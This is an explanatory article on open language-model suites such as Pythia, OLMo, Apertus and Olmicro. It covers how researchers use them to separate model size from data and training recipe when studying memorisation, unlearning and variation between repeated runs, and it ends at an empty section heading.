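# Language model suites across sizes and training checkpoints, and what they show about unlearning

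## What memorisation, unlearning and a model suite are

A model suite is a set of language models that a developer trains at several sizes using the same method and releases for comparison. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Many suites also include copies saved at different points in training, and some include the training text itself. Researchers use suites to study how models change as they get larger. Their subjects include memorisation, the storing of particular training texts in a model's parameters, and unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model.

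### Training by next-token prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The simplest rule for picking is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that greedy text is often generic and repetitive, and that the same input always gives the same output. This repeatability is convenient for experiments, though awkward for a chatbot.

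Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really follows, and takes the negative logarithm of it. That number is the loss. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For a sequence of L tokens the program averages over positions:

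$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

It then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss and moves the parameter slightly that way, a procedure called gradient descent.

The program processes sequences in groups called batches, and one update of the parameters from one batch is a training step. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, the suite that most of the later studies use, on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each step covered about 2.1 million tokens, and the full run of 300 billion tokens took 143,000 steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at a given step. If the developer also publishes the data order, which is the order in which the texts went into training, anyone can work out which texts a checkpoint had been trained on. Fine-tuning is shorter further training on chosen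 data, such as instructions paired with good responses, and usually comes after pretraining.

Researchers often report perplexity instead of loss. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) defines perplexity as the exponential of the loss, and it is easier to picture than the loss itself. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model has a very low perplexity on a training text but a much higher one on comparable unseen texts, that is a hint that it has memorised the training text.

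### Memorised text and known facts

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines memorisation in a way that a computer can check. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it directly follows some k tokens in the training data and the model produces it by greedy decoding when given those k tokens. For example, suppose the training data include a sentence that begins "My phone number is" and then gives someone's number. The number is extractable if the model outputs the right digits when given those opening words.

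The test is all or nothing, so a single wrong token makes a sequence fail. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, added a graded measure, the memorisation score. They gave Pythia models the first M tokens of a training sequence, let each model generate N more, and counted the positions at which the output G agreed with the true sequence S:

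$$\text{score}(M,N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left(S_{M+i} = G_{M+i}\right)$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 when they differ. Both M and N were 32 in the experiments. A score of 1 means the sequence is extractable.

An invented example with N = 8 shows how the score behaves. The prompt is "The keeper of the lighthouse", and for simplicity each word counts as one token.

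| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | lit | the | lamp | at | six | every | winter | evening | |
| Output A | lit | the | lamp | at | dusk | every | winter | evening | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Output B | lit | the | old | lamp | at | six | every | winter | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Output B contains seven of the eight words in the right order, but the extra "old" shifts every later word by one place, so the score drops sharply. A model can therefore score low even when it has recalled the text almost perfectly.

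A match can also mislead in the other direction, because some text is easy to predict without having been in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, was given the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. It reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The Pythia work uses 32-token continuations, which fall between these lengths, so a few of its matches are probably false.

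This matters for any claim about size, because a larger model predicts text better and would get more matches even if it memorised no more. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues took passages from the Pile, a public collection of English text, and over-represented heavily repeated ones. They tested the passages on EleutherAI's GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, and on OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages, and a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%. Larger GPT-Neo models completed more, while the GPT-2 results hardly rose with size, so better prediction alone cannot explain the increase in GPT-Neo.

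Failure to extract a text is weaker evidence about memorisation than success is. The largest model in the same experiments, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the sequences given 50 tokens of context and 65% given 450. Cooper and colleagues found a wider gap when they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the novel *The Da Vinci Code*. After they removed quotations from older works, the model gave the text a higher probability for 68.5% of the book than it gave any comparable passage in a newer book by the same author, which is good evidence of memorisation. Yet the model would be likely to produce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. An unlearning method could therefore make a passage unextractable in practice by lowering its probability, but still leave much of it stored.

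Another definition, counterfactual memorisation, compares a model's performance on a text with how it would have performed if the text had been left out of training. This is closer to what most people mean by memorisation, but measuring it takes much more compute.

Verbatim memorisation is also different from knowing a fact. A model can know where someone works without being able to recite any sentence that says so, and that knowledge can survive a change of wording. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on invented biographies and then, in one test, fine-tuned them to reply "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. When given the opening of a biography instead of a question, the models still filled in the details, with scores that never fell below 98%. Conversely, a model may stop reciting a passage but still answer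 questions about its content. Anyone testing for removal has to choose which to measure, or measure both.

### Taking data out of a trained model

People may want data removed from a model for legal reasons. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have personal data erased, which is hard to honour if a model can recite the data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024 (later set aside in court) and the lawsuits in which several newspapers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of using their articles without permission. Developers may also want a model to lose knowledge that would help with an attack, a safety reason that *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

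These requests differ in how precisely anyone can say what to remove. A newspaper can list its articles, but nobody can identify every document from which a model learned some piece of chemistry. Where a list exists, it is called the forget set, and the obvious standard of success is to match a reference model, which is trained in the same way on everything else.

Exact unlearning meets this standard in full. Training involves chance, because the starting parameters and the shuffling of the data depend on a random seed, so two runs on identical data give two somewhat different models. The definition therefore compares whole distributions of possible models. Write D for the training data and F for the forget set, and let D∖F be what remains when F is taken away. In the version that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use, unlearning is exact if

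$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \;\overset{d}{=}\; \text{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as".

Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies the definition but requires a second training run. SISA, a method from 2021, reduces the retraining by dividing the data into shards in advance, so that deleting an item requires retraining only on the shard that contained it. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining takes too much compute for models with billions of parameters. The developer must also plan for deletion before training, so SISA can't be applied to a finished model.

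Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model. In the strict sense, the result must lie within a stated distance of the reference model. Most work on language models uses a looser standard. Researchers fine-tune the model, then check that it no longer gives the unwanted answers and that its utility, meaning its performance on everything else, has held up.

Yoon and colleagues object to calling this unlearning. If the score rewards wrong answers on the forget set, a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. The reference model might score lower, since it could still answer some of the questions using what it learned from other data. Qiu and colleagues accept the reference model as the ideal but say that retraining is generally infeasible for large models, and that outsiders often cannot get the data. They settle for a model that no longer memorises the forget set and keeps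 the rest. Yoon and colleagues seem right about what the scores can prove, and Qiu and colleagues are right about the difficulty of retraining large models. This makes it harder to study the effect of size, because researchers can train a reference model mainly when the model is small, which is where the results matter least to developers of large systems.

Most methods that adjust a finished model minimise a sum of two terms:

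$$\text{total loss} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\left[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\left[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x)\right]$$

The 𝔼 signs denote averages, the first over the forget set and the second over the retain set, which is data used to preserve the model's other abilities. The loss ℓ_retain is usually the ordinary next-token loss. The weight α sets the balance between the two averages. If α is too low, the model gets worse in general, and if it is too high, the model forgets little.

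Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The simplest choice is gradient ascent, which uses the negative of the ordinary pretraining loss on the forget set. Minimising the total loss then raises the pretraining loss on those texts, so the model gives their tokens less and less probability.

Nothing in this term makes training stop, because the loss on a token is −log p, which has no upper limit. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.01 raises the loss from about 0.1 to 4.6, and lowering it again to 0.0001 raises it to 9.2. A reference model would give an ordinary passage that it had never been trained on an ordinary probability, but gradient ascent can push the probability below that level. It also affects harmless material, because a forget set consists largely of common words and phrases that the model needs elsewhere. The retain term and an early stop limit the damage, but both have to be tuned by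 hand, and settings that suit one model may not suit a larger one.

### Telling size apart from data and recipe

Models from different developers differ in their training data, in how often each text occurs in it, and in many details of training, so comparing two of them does not isolate the effect of size. Carlini and colleagues encountered this problem when they repeated their tests on OPT, a family of models from Meta. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller fraction of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million, although it was more than 500 times as large. Someone comparing only these two models would conclude that memorisation falls as models grow, although it rose with size within each family.

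OPT's developers trained it on part of the Pile and other sources, and had removed duplicates from the data. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful curation and training had reduced memorisation or whether a modest shift in the data had changed which texts the model memorised. Comparisons within the GPT-Neo family are also imperfect because the training data vary slightly between models, which is partly why Biderman and colleagues did not use that family for their memorisation study.

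Unlearning results have the same weakness. Suppose a method removes a passage from a small model but fails on a large one from another developer. Text may be harder to remove from larger models, or the large model's training data may have contained the passage fifty times instead of twice. A suite rules out most explanations other than size. The Pythia models, for instance, were all trained on the same data in the same order, and *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) relies on that fixed order to treat differences in memorisation between them as effects of scale.

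Size matters in practice because unlearning experiments have mostly used small models. Qiu and colleagues reviewed more than 180 papers and found that they were largely limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although the OPT family had already reached 175 billion in 2022. A company that has to delete someone's data from a model of that size must extrapolate from results on smaller models, and only comparisons in which little besides size changes can show how far to trust that extrapolation.

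## How Pythia and later suites are built and what they hold constant

EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 so that researchers could compare models that differ in little besides size. The original suite's eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same order. Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used the same batch size for every model, although it was four to eight times the usual size for models with fewer than a billion parameters. They also gave every model the same internal layout, although the common advice was to avoid that layout below 6 billion parameters. They expected these choices to hurt performance, but Pythia models scored about as well on standard tests as OPT models of the same size.

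### Pythia's data and checkpoints

The training text comes from the Pile, whose 22 English-language sources include academic papers, web pages, books, YouTube subtitles and computer code. The training program shuffles the documents, joins them and cuts the result into sequences, as van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues explain in *PolyPythias* (2025). A sequence can therefore contain part of a long document or several short ones.

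The Pile has about 334 billion tokens, but a full training run uses only 300 billion, so the standard models never trained on roughly a tenth of it. Researchers can use that remainder as unseen text of the same kind, provided they check that none of it is duplicated in the part the models trained on.

EleutherAI also trained a second copy of the suite after removing near-duplicate documents from the Pile, which left about 207 billion tokens. Training ran for the same number of steps, so these models went through their data about 1.45 times, starting the second pass near step 98,700. EleutherAI's label for them, "deduped", is easy to misread because nearly half of the data was used twice. The filtering would also miss a paragraph repeated across otherwise different documents. And because the Pile deliberately repeats some of its sources, removing duplicates changed the mix of text. Differences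 between the standard and deduplicated models of one size are therefore good but imperfect evidence about the effects of repetition.

Each model comes with 154 checkpoints. The first is the untrained model at step 0, the next ten are at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. From step 1,000 onwards, neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

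This is EleutherAI's second version of the suite. In the first version, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches twice as large as the others. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, fell to zero by the end of training in the two largest models but only to a tenth of its starting value in the rest. Biderman and colleagues corrected both inconsistencies and retrained every model, which took about 136,000 GPU-hours for each copy of the suite. Test scores hardly changed. The old models are still online, and for the three trained with larger batches, the label "step1000" refers to the 500th update, so anyone building on an early Pythia study should check which version it used.

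Pythia's budget covered only one training run per size. Biderman and colleagues estimated that a rigorous study of chance variation using 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. The PolyPythias project later added nine runs at each of five sizes up to 410M parameters.

EleutherAI added 14M and 31M models in November 2023, and accounts of their training data conflict. The project's documentation, in a copy kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists both as trained on the standard Pile. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the 14M model was trained only on the deduplicated Pile and has no standard version. A possible explanation comes from an independent note, *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, which reports that until February 2026 the models under the standard names were ones trained on deduplicated data, and that standard models have since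 replaced them. If that is right, some older results for these two sizes describe different models from the ones researchers download today.

### Tracing a text to a training step

Because the data order is public, a researcher can calculate when any sequence went through training. Number the sequences from zero in the order of training. Each step takes the next 1,024 of them, so sequence n belongs to step

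$$\text{step}(n) = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{1024} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For sequence 23,000,000 the division gives 22,460.94, so the sequence was part of the 22,461st update. The checkpoint at step 22,000 is the last one from before the model trained on it, and the checkpoint at step 23,000 is the first one from afterwards.

A simple test is to give both checkpoints the first 32 tokens of the sequence and compare the memorisation scores of their continuations. All eight model sizes trained on the sequence at the same step, so a researcher can use the same pair of checkpoints for each size and see whether the score rises more in the 12B model than in the 70M model.

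The difference between the two checkpoints reflects more than the effect of that one sequence. Between them the model also trained on 1,023,999 other sequences, which may have made it better at predicting this kind of text in general. It also went through 539 more updates after the one that included the sequence, and could have lost some of what it had stored. Researchers can estimate the general improvement using similar sequences from later in the order, which neither checkpoint had trained on. They also have to look for other copies of the text, because a passage that already occurred in sequence 4 million is not new to the model at step 22,461.

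Finding a text's sequence number takes more work than the arithmetic. EleutherAI provides the shuffled data as files of tokens and a program that extracts the batches between any two steps. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each token fits in two bytes and the text of a full run takes up about 600 gigabytes. EleutherAI recommends downloading these files rather than processing the raw Pile again, because reprocessing may not reproduce the original order.

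All of this depends on access to the Pile. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* links to the dataset's official website and a community mirror, but a working link does not establish that copying the contents is lawful. EleutherAI released the models under a permissive licence, but that licence gives no rights over the documents in the Pile, which come from many authors and companies. If the files became unavailable, the models would still run and the published results would stand, but new researchers could no longer check which texts a checkpoint had trained on or train a reference model for an unlearning test.

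### What changes along with size

The models are trained on the same data in the same order, but they differ in more than size. In the table below, layers are the processing stages a token passes through, and width is how many numbers represent the token at each stage. The last column is the 299.9 billion training tokens divided by the model's total number of parameters.

| Model | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Parameters outside the embeddings | Training tokens per parameter |
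|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 0.00100 | 19M | 4,258 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 0.00060 | 85M | 1,848 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.00030 | 302M | 740 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.00030 | 806M | 296 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.00020 | 1.21B | 212 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 2.52B | 108 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 6.44B | 44 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 11.33B | 25 |

Width and depth don't increase steadily with model size. The 1B model has twice the width of the 410M model but only two thirds as many layers. If a behaviour appeared at 1B and not at 410M, the cause could be the greater width, the smaller depth or the number of parameters. The 1.4B model is a useful check because it has the depth of the 410M model and the width of the 1B model.

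The peak learning rate is about eight times as high for the smallest model as for the largest. This matters for memorisation because the learning rate affects how strongly one text can change the parameters. The rate also falls to a tenth of its peak during each run, so the model trains on texts near the end at a different rate from texts near the beginning.

The size of a Pythia model can be measured with or without its embedding parameters, the tables that convert tokens into numbers at the start of the model and back into token probabilities at the end. These make up 73% of the 70M model but only 4% of the 12B model, so the largest model is about 168 times the size of the smallest with embeddings and about 600 times without them. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out for most analyses. The choice affects how steep a curve of memorisation against size looks, especially among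 the small models.

The most important difference is in tokens per parameter. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the 70M model had about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model had 25. If the 12B model memorises more, the cause could be its size itself or its having far more parameters per token of training text. Size and parameters per token always change together in finished Pythia models.

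A researcher can try to separate the effect of model size from that of tokens per parameter by comparing the finished 12B model with a partly trained smaller one. The 1.4B model reaches the finished 12B model's ratio of 25 tokens per parameter at about step 17,000. But by then it has trained on only 36 billion tokens, which leaves out most of the texts that the 12B model trained on. Its learning rate is also still close to the peak, while the 12B model's has finished declining.

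No suite can hold both the number of training tokens and the number of tokens per parameter constant across model sizes. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, larger models get fewer tokens per parameter. Keeping that ratio constant requires training larger models on more tokens. Researchers could separate the effects by training each size on several amounts of data, but Pythia uses only one amount.

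The models also have some smaller inconsistencies. EleutherAI trained the 1B model in a different number format from the others because, in the usual format, its loss jumped late in training and did not recover. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* also reports that a missing setting gave the 6.9B and 12B models different starting parameters from the smaller sizes. This probably matters little for most questions, but if it is right, a sudden change between 2.8B and 6.9B deserves more suspicion than one between 1.4B and 2.8B. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists 50,304 rows in the output table of the 1B model and 50,432 in that of the 6.9B model, but this difference is harmless because the extra rows are padding and both models use the same tokens.

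### Suites before and after Pythia

Before Pythia, researchers studying model size had to use looser collections of models. EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo family ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, but its members differ in training data, code, and how they split text into tokens. Biderman and colleagues say that it is not, strictly speaking, a suite, although many people used it as one.

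Meta's OPT has nine sizes, the largest far bigger than any Pythia model, but Meta did not publish the training data and released fewer than ten checkpoints, for only three of the sizes. BigScience's BLOOM came closer to a controlled comparison. Its five models, from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, were mostly trained on the same data in the same order. When training became unstable, however, the developers went back to an earlier point and skipped the sequences that had caused trouble. They did not record which sequences each model skipped, so nobody can be sure that all five were trained on a particular text. This hardly matters for a study of average performance, but it is a serious problem for anyone tracing one passage.

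Several later releases are more open than these and much larger than Pythia. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed the OLMo series, whose second generation has models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as including the full training data and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 has since added a 1B model, which *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses along with others. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses checkpoints of the 7B model from 1 billion tokens onwards, and reports that the main stage of the model's training was a single pass over about 4 trillion tokens.

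The order of OLMo 2's training data can be recovered. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, reran Ai2's data program and trained their own models on the exact sequences from the first 20,000 steps. Those steps covered 40 billion tokens for the 1B model and 80 billion for the 7B model. Because the batch sizes differ, researchers cannot use the same step number to compare the two models, as they can with Pythia.

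Ai2 (2025) released the next generation, Olmo 3, at 7B and 32B together with its 5.9-trillion-token dataset. Training has three stages with separate step counts, so a researcher tracing a text to a point in training has to find the stage before the step. The checkpoints in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) run to step 1,413,814 in the first stage, 47,600 in the second and 11,921 in the third.

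Hernández-Cano and colleagues built Apertus, a multilingual suite from EPFL, ETH Zurich and partner institutions, with 8B and 70B parameters. Both models were trained on 15 trillion tokens, but the sequence of data differed. The 70B model had a second stage, from 5 to 9 trillion tokens, that used a new selection of English web text. The 8B model skipped that stage, staying on the first selection until 7 trillion tokens and then moving to the third stage. The models also used different batch sizes, and the 8B model's peak learning rate was eleven times that of the 70B model.

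Apertus also leaves about 2% of the tokens out of its training loss, so that the models are less likely to learn passages word for word. This makes the suite a poor guide to how memorisation grows with model size under ordinary training.

In September 2026, the Abu Dhabi institute IFM released K2 Horizon, a suite of six models of up to 375 billion parameters, with training data and intermediate checkpoints, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30. It modelled the suite on Pythia, with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all trained with the same three-stage recipe.

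| Suite | Sizes | Pretraining tokens | Checkpoints | Training data | Same data order at every size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 70M to 12B, eight sizes | 300B at every size | 154 per model | Open, in training order | Yes |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | About 4T at 7B (main stage) | Thousands | Open | Batches differ between 1B and 7B |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7B, 32B | From a 5.9T dataset | Yes, over three stages | Open | Unconfirmed |
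| Apertus (2025) | 8B, 70B | 15T at both sizes | Yes | Open sources, with scripts to rebuild the set | No |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | Six models, up to 375B | Unconfirmed | Yes | Open | Unconfirmed |
| Olmicro (2026) | 275M to 2.7B, five sizes | 423B to 5.07T, rising with size | 1,707 in total | Open | At most in part, since totals differ |

The main argument for replacing Pythia is that its models are weak by current standards. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out that even the 12B model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, left out every Pythia model below 410M because of poor performance. This weakness matters more for studying unlearning than for studying verbatim memorisation, which even a weak model can show. Testing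 whether a model has kept its other abilities after unlearning requires that it had those abilities beforehand.

Pythia's models also trained on little text for their size. Pythia 6.9B trained on 44 tokens per parameter, while OLMo 2 7B, which is almost the same size, used about 570 in its main training stage. A result about how much the Pythia model memorises, or how easily it forgets, may not hold for a model that trained on about 13 times as much text.

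Olmicro keeps D/N fairly level across sizes and lets D vary, while Pythia does the reverse. Olmicro's smallest model had about 1,500 pretraining tokens per parameter and its largest about 1,900, even though the amount of text grew twelvefold. This suits the study of general ability. Ai2 fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller models and predicted the 2.7B model's score to within 0.3 points. Olmicro is less suitable for following one text across sizes, because the 2.7B model may have trained on a passage that was missing from the 275M model's training data or appeared there less often. In Pythia, the 70M model trained on every passage that the 12B model did, at the same step and the same number of times.

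## What comparing checkpoints, sizes and repeated runs shows about training

Biderman and colleagues released Pythia with several case studies. In one, they measured existing checkpoints. In another, they changed the training text and reran the last part of training, which gives much stronger evidence about cause and effect.

### Frequent terms and swapped pronouns

In the study of existing checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues tested whether models do better on terms that occur often in their training data. They gave models trained on deduplicated data arithmetic problems such as "What is 24 times 7?", with a first number from 0 to 99 and a second from 1 to 50. They averaged accuracy for each first number and counted how often that number had occurred in the text each checkpoint had trained on. They also tested the models on trivia questions, counting the training sequences that contained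 all the important names in a question and its answer.

They report that after step 65,000, a little under halfway through training, accuracy began to increase with frequency in models of 2.8 billion parameters and above, while smaller models mostly showed no such link. The table gives their results for multiplication with four solved examples in the prompt. Each figure is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth, in percentage points.

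| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

The difference between sizes is clear, but the timing is less clear. Both larger models already had a gap of about 30 points at step 39,000, which looks more like steady growth than a sudden change. Part of the later rise may come from repetition, since the last two rows fall in these models' second pass through the data. The small models got few sums right at any frequency, so their gap could not be large. The gap also depended on the prompt. Without solved examples, the 2.8B model's gap shrank from 8.8 points to 4.0 over the same period.

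Other open models also show a link between how often a fact appears in the training data and whether the model recalls it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested an early 7B OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between a fact's frequency and the model's chance of recalling it was weak after 41 billion tokens and very strong (0.95) after about 125 billion. Pythia's step 65,000 corresponds to 136 billion tokens, so the two results are compatible, although the tasks differ and Liu and colleagues studied only one size. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) suggests that size may matter, though it compares too few models (three) to settle this. Its 1B OLMo model needed far more exposure to a type of fact than a 6B and a 7B model did before it represented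 such facts in a simple, regular form.

Although the suite controls other aspects of training, the frequency study is observational, so it does not establish that frequency itself improves accuracy. Nobody set how often each number occurs in the Pile, and common numbers differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, some of the most common numbers, such as 1, 2 and 10, are also the easiest to multiply by.

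For the pronoun study, Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training (7% of the run) for the 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B models, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They started from saved checkpoints, kept the texts in the same order, and restored the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to calculate each update. They also made a second version of the 1.4B model by repeating the last 63 billion tokens (21% of the run) with the same change.

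This is an intervention because the researchers changed the variable whose effect they wanted to measure. The original run is the control. The two runs are identical up to the branching point, and after that their training data differ only in the pronouns.

The researchers then tested the models for gender stereotypes. In one test, adapted from the WinoBias benchmark, a model chooses "him" or "her" to replace, for example, "the librarian" in a sentence about a mover and a librarian. The swap reduced stereotyped answers at every size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. A second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, also showed less bias at every size, most clearly in the larger models. The models' general ability to predict text hardly suffered.

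Four models moved in the same direction, which is good evidence that the pronouns had an effect. The evidence that the effect grows with size is weaker, because each size had only one altered run of each kind and the larger models had more bias to reduce. Van der Wal and colleagues later found that scores on bias tests vary a lot between otherwise identical runs, which they attributed to unreliable tests.

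Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested the effect of frequency by changing it in the training data. They trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch, three times for each version of the data, and asked them which of two countries was larger. France occurs about three times as often as Brazil in the text they used, so a model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country gets that pair wrong. Models trained on ordinary text went through an early phase of picking the more frequently mentioned country. This phase was much weaker when the researchers resampled the text so that countries occurred about equally often.

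Uneven frequencies therefore caused the early habit, at least in small models whose data included some practice sentences for the task. Chan and colleagues found the same order of phases in OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes. The OLMo 2 results are observational because nobody changed the models' training data.

### Ten runs at each of five sizes

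With only one run per size, Pythia cannot show how much a result depends on chance. To measure this, van der Wal and colleagues trained nine more runs, called PolyPythias, at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). This brought the total to ten runs per size and added about 7,000 checkpoints. Each new seed changes the starting parameters and the data order. It also changes which documents are joined in a sequence, so a researcher cannot simply look up the same 2,048-token sequence in two runs.

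The runs followed much the same timetable. Models began to answer better than chance around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000 they developed most of their internal representation of grammar and word meaning. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this by training small classifiers to read that information from the model. The researchers report that most of the improvement in test scores came between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This fits the 410M models best, because accuracy at all the smaller sizes dropped at some point in this period.

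Final accuracy was generally similar from one seed to another, but individual answers were not. To compare answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. If every question has four options and each model chooses each option equally often, p_e is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 means the models give the same answer on 62.5% of the questions.

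Agreement with the original run peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The early peak probably occurred because the models made the same wrong default choice. At the end of training, two runs could score almost the same and still give different answers to three questions in eight.

One fact or passage might survive unlearning in the 410M model but not in the 160M model even if size had no effect, and another pair of runs might give the reverse result.

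Averages are safer, but a small difference can still mislead. Suppose that scores from separate runs have a standard deviation of σ at both of two sizes. If a researcher trains n models at each size, the difference between the two average scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If results vary between repeated runs with standard deviation σ at each of two model sizes, the difference between the sizes' average results has a standard deviation of about 1.41σ with one run per size and about 0.45σ with ten. A common rule of thumb is to require a difference of at least two standard deviations, so single runs can reliably reveal only effects of about 2.8σ or more. Single runs also give no estimate of σ.

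Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. None of the 40 or so runs at smaller sizes did. Van der Wal and colleagues found that simple statistics of the parameters distinguished these two runs well before their scores fell. A description of normal training fitted to the 31M, 70M or 160M models also identified them, but only once it had data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much computing time. With only ten runs, two of them extreme, a good statistical fit is not very surprising.

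The suite has no repeated runs above 410M, although the frequency effect appears only at 2.8B and above. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another group's ten runs of a 7B model, but that group has not released the intermediate checkpoints. Results from other models suggest that chance still matters at larger sizes. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a short warm-up on artificial symbol sequences improves 3B models. Across three seeds, the gain in average score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A researcher with only one run could therefore have concluded that the warm-up helped grammar or that it harmed it.

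By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly across eight runs of 1.3B models, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the starting parameters changed. Batch size may be one reason for the difference, since large batches like Pythia's average out some of the randomness in each update.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much a score moves between the last few checkpoints of one run, which takes less compute than training a large model several times. Researchers could do this for Pythia 12B today. It gives a rough estimate of the noise in an average score, but it is a poor guide to how much individual answers vary between runs. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all of their training history, so they should agree far more than two independent runs would.

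### Where repeated runs differ most

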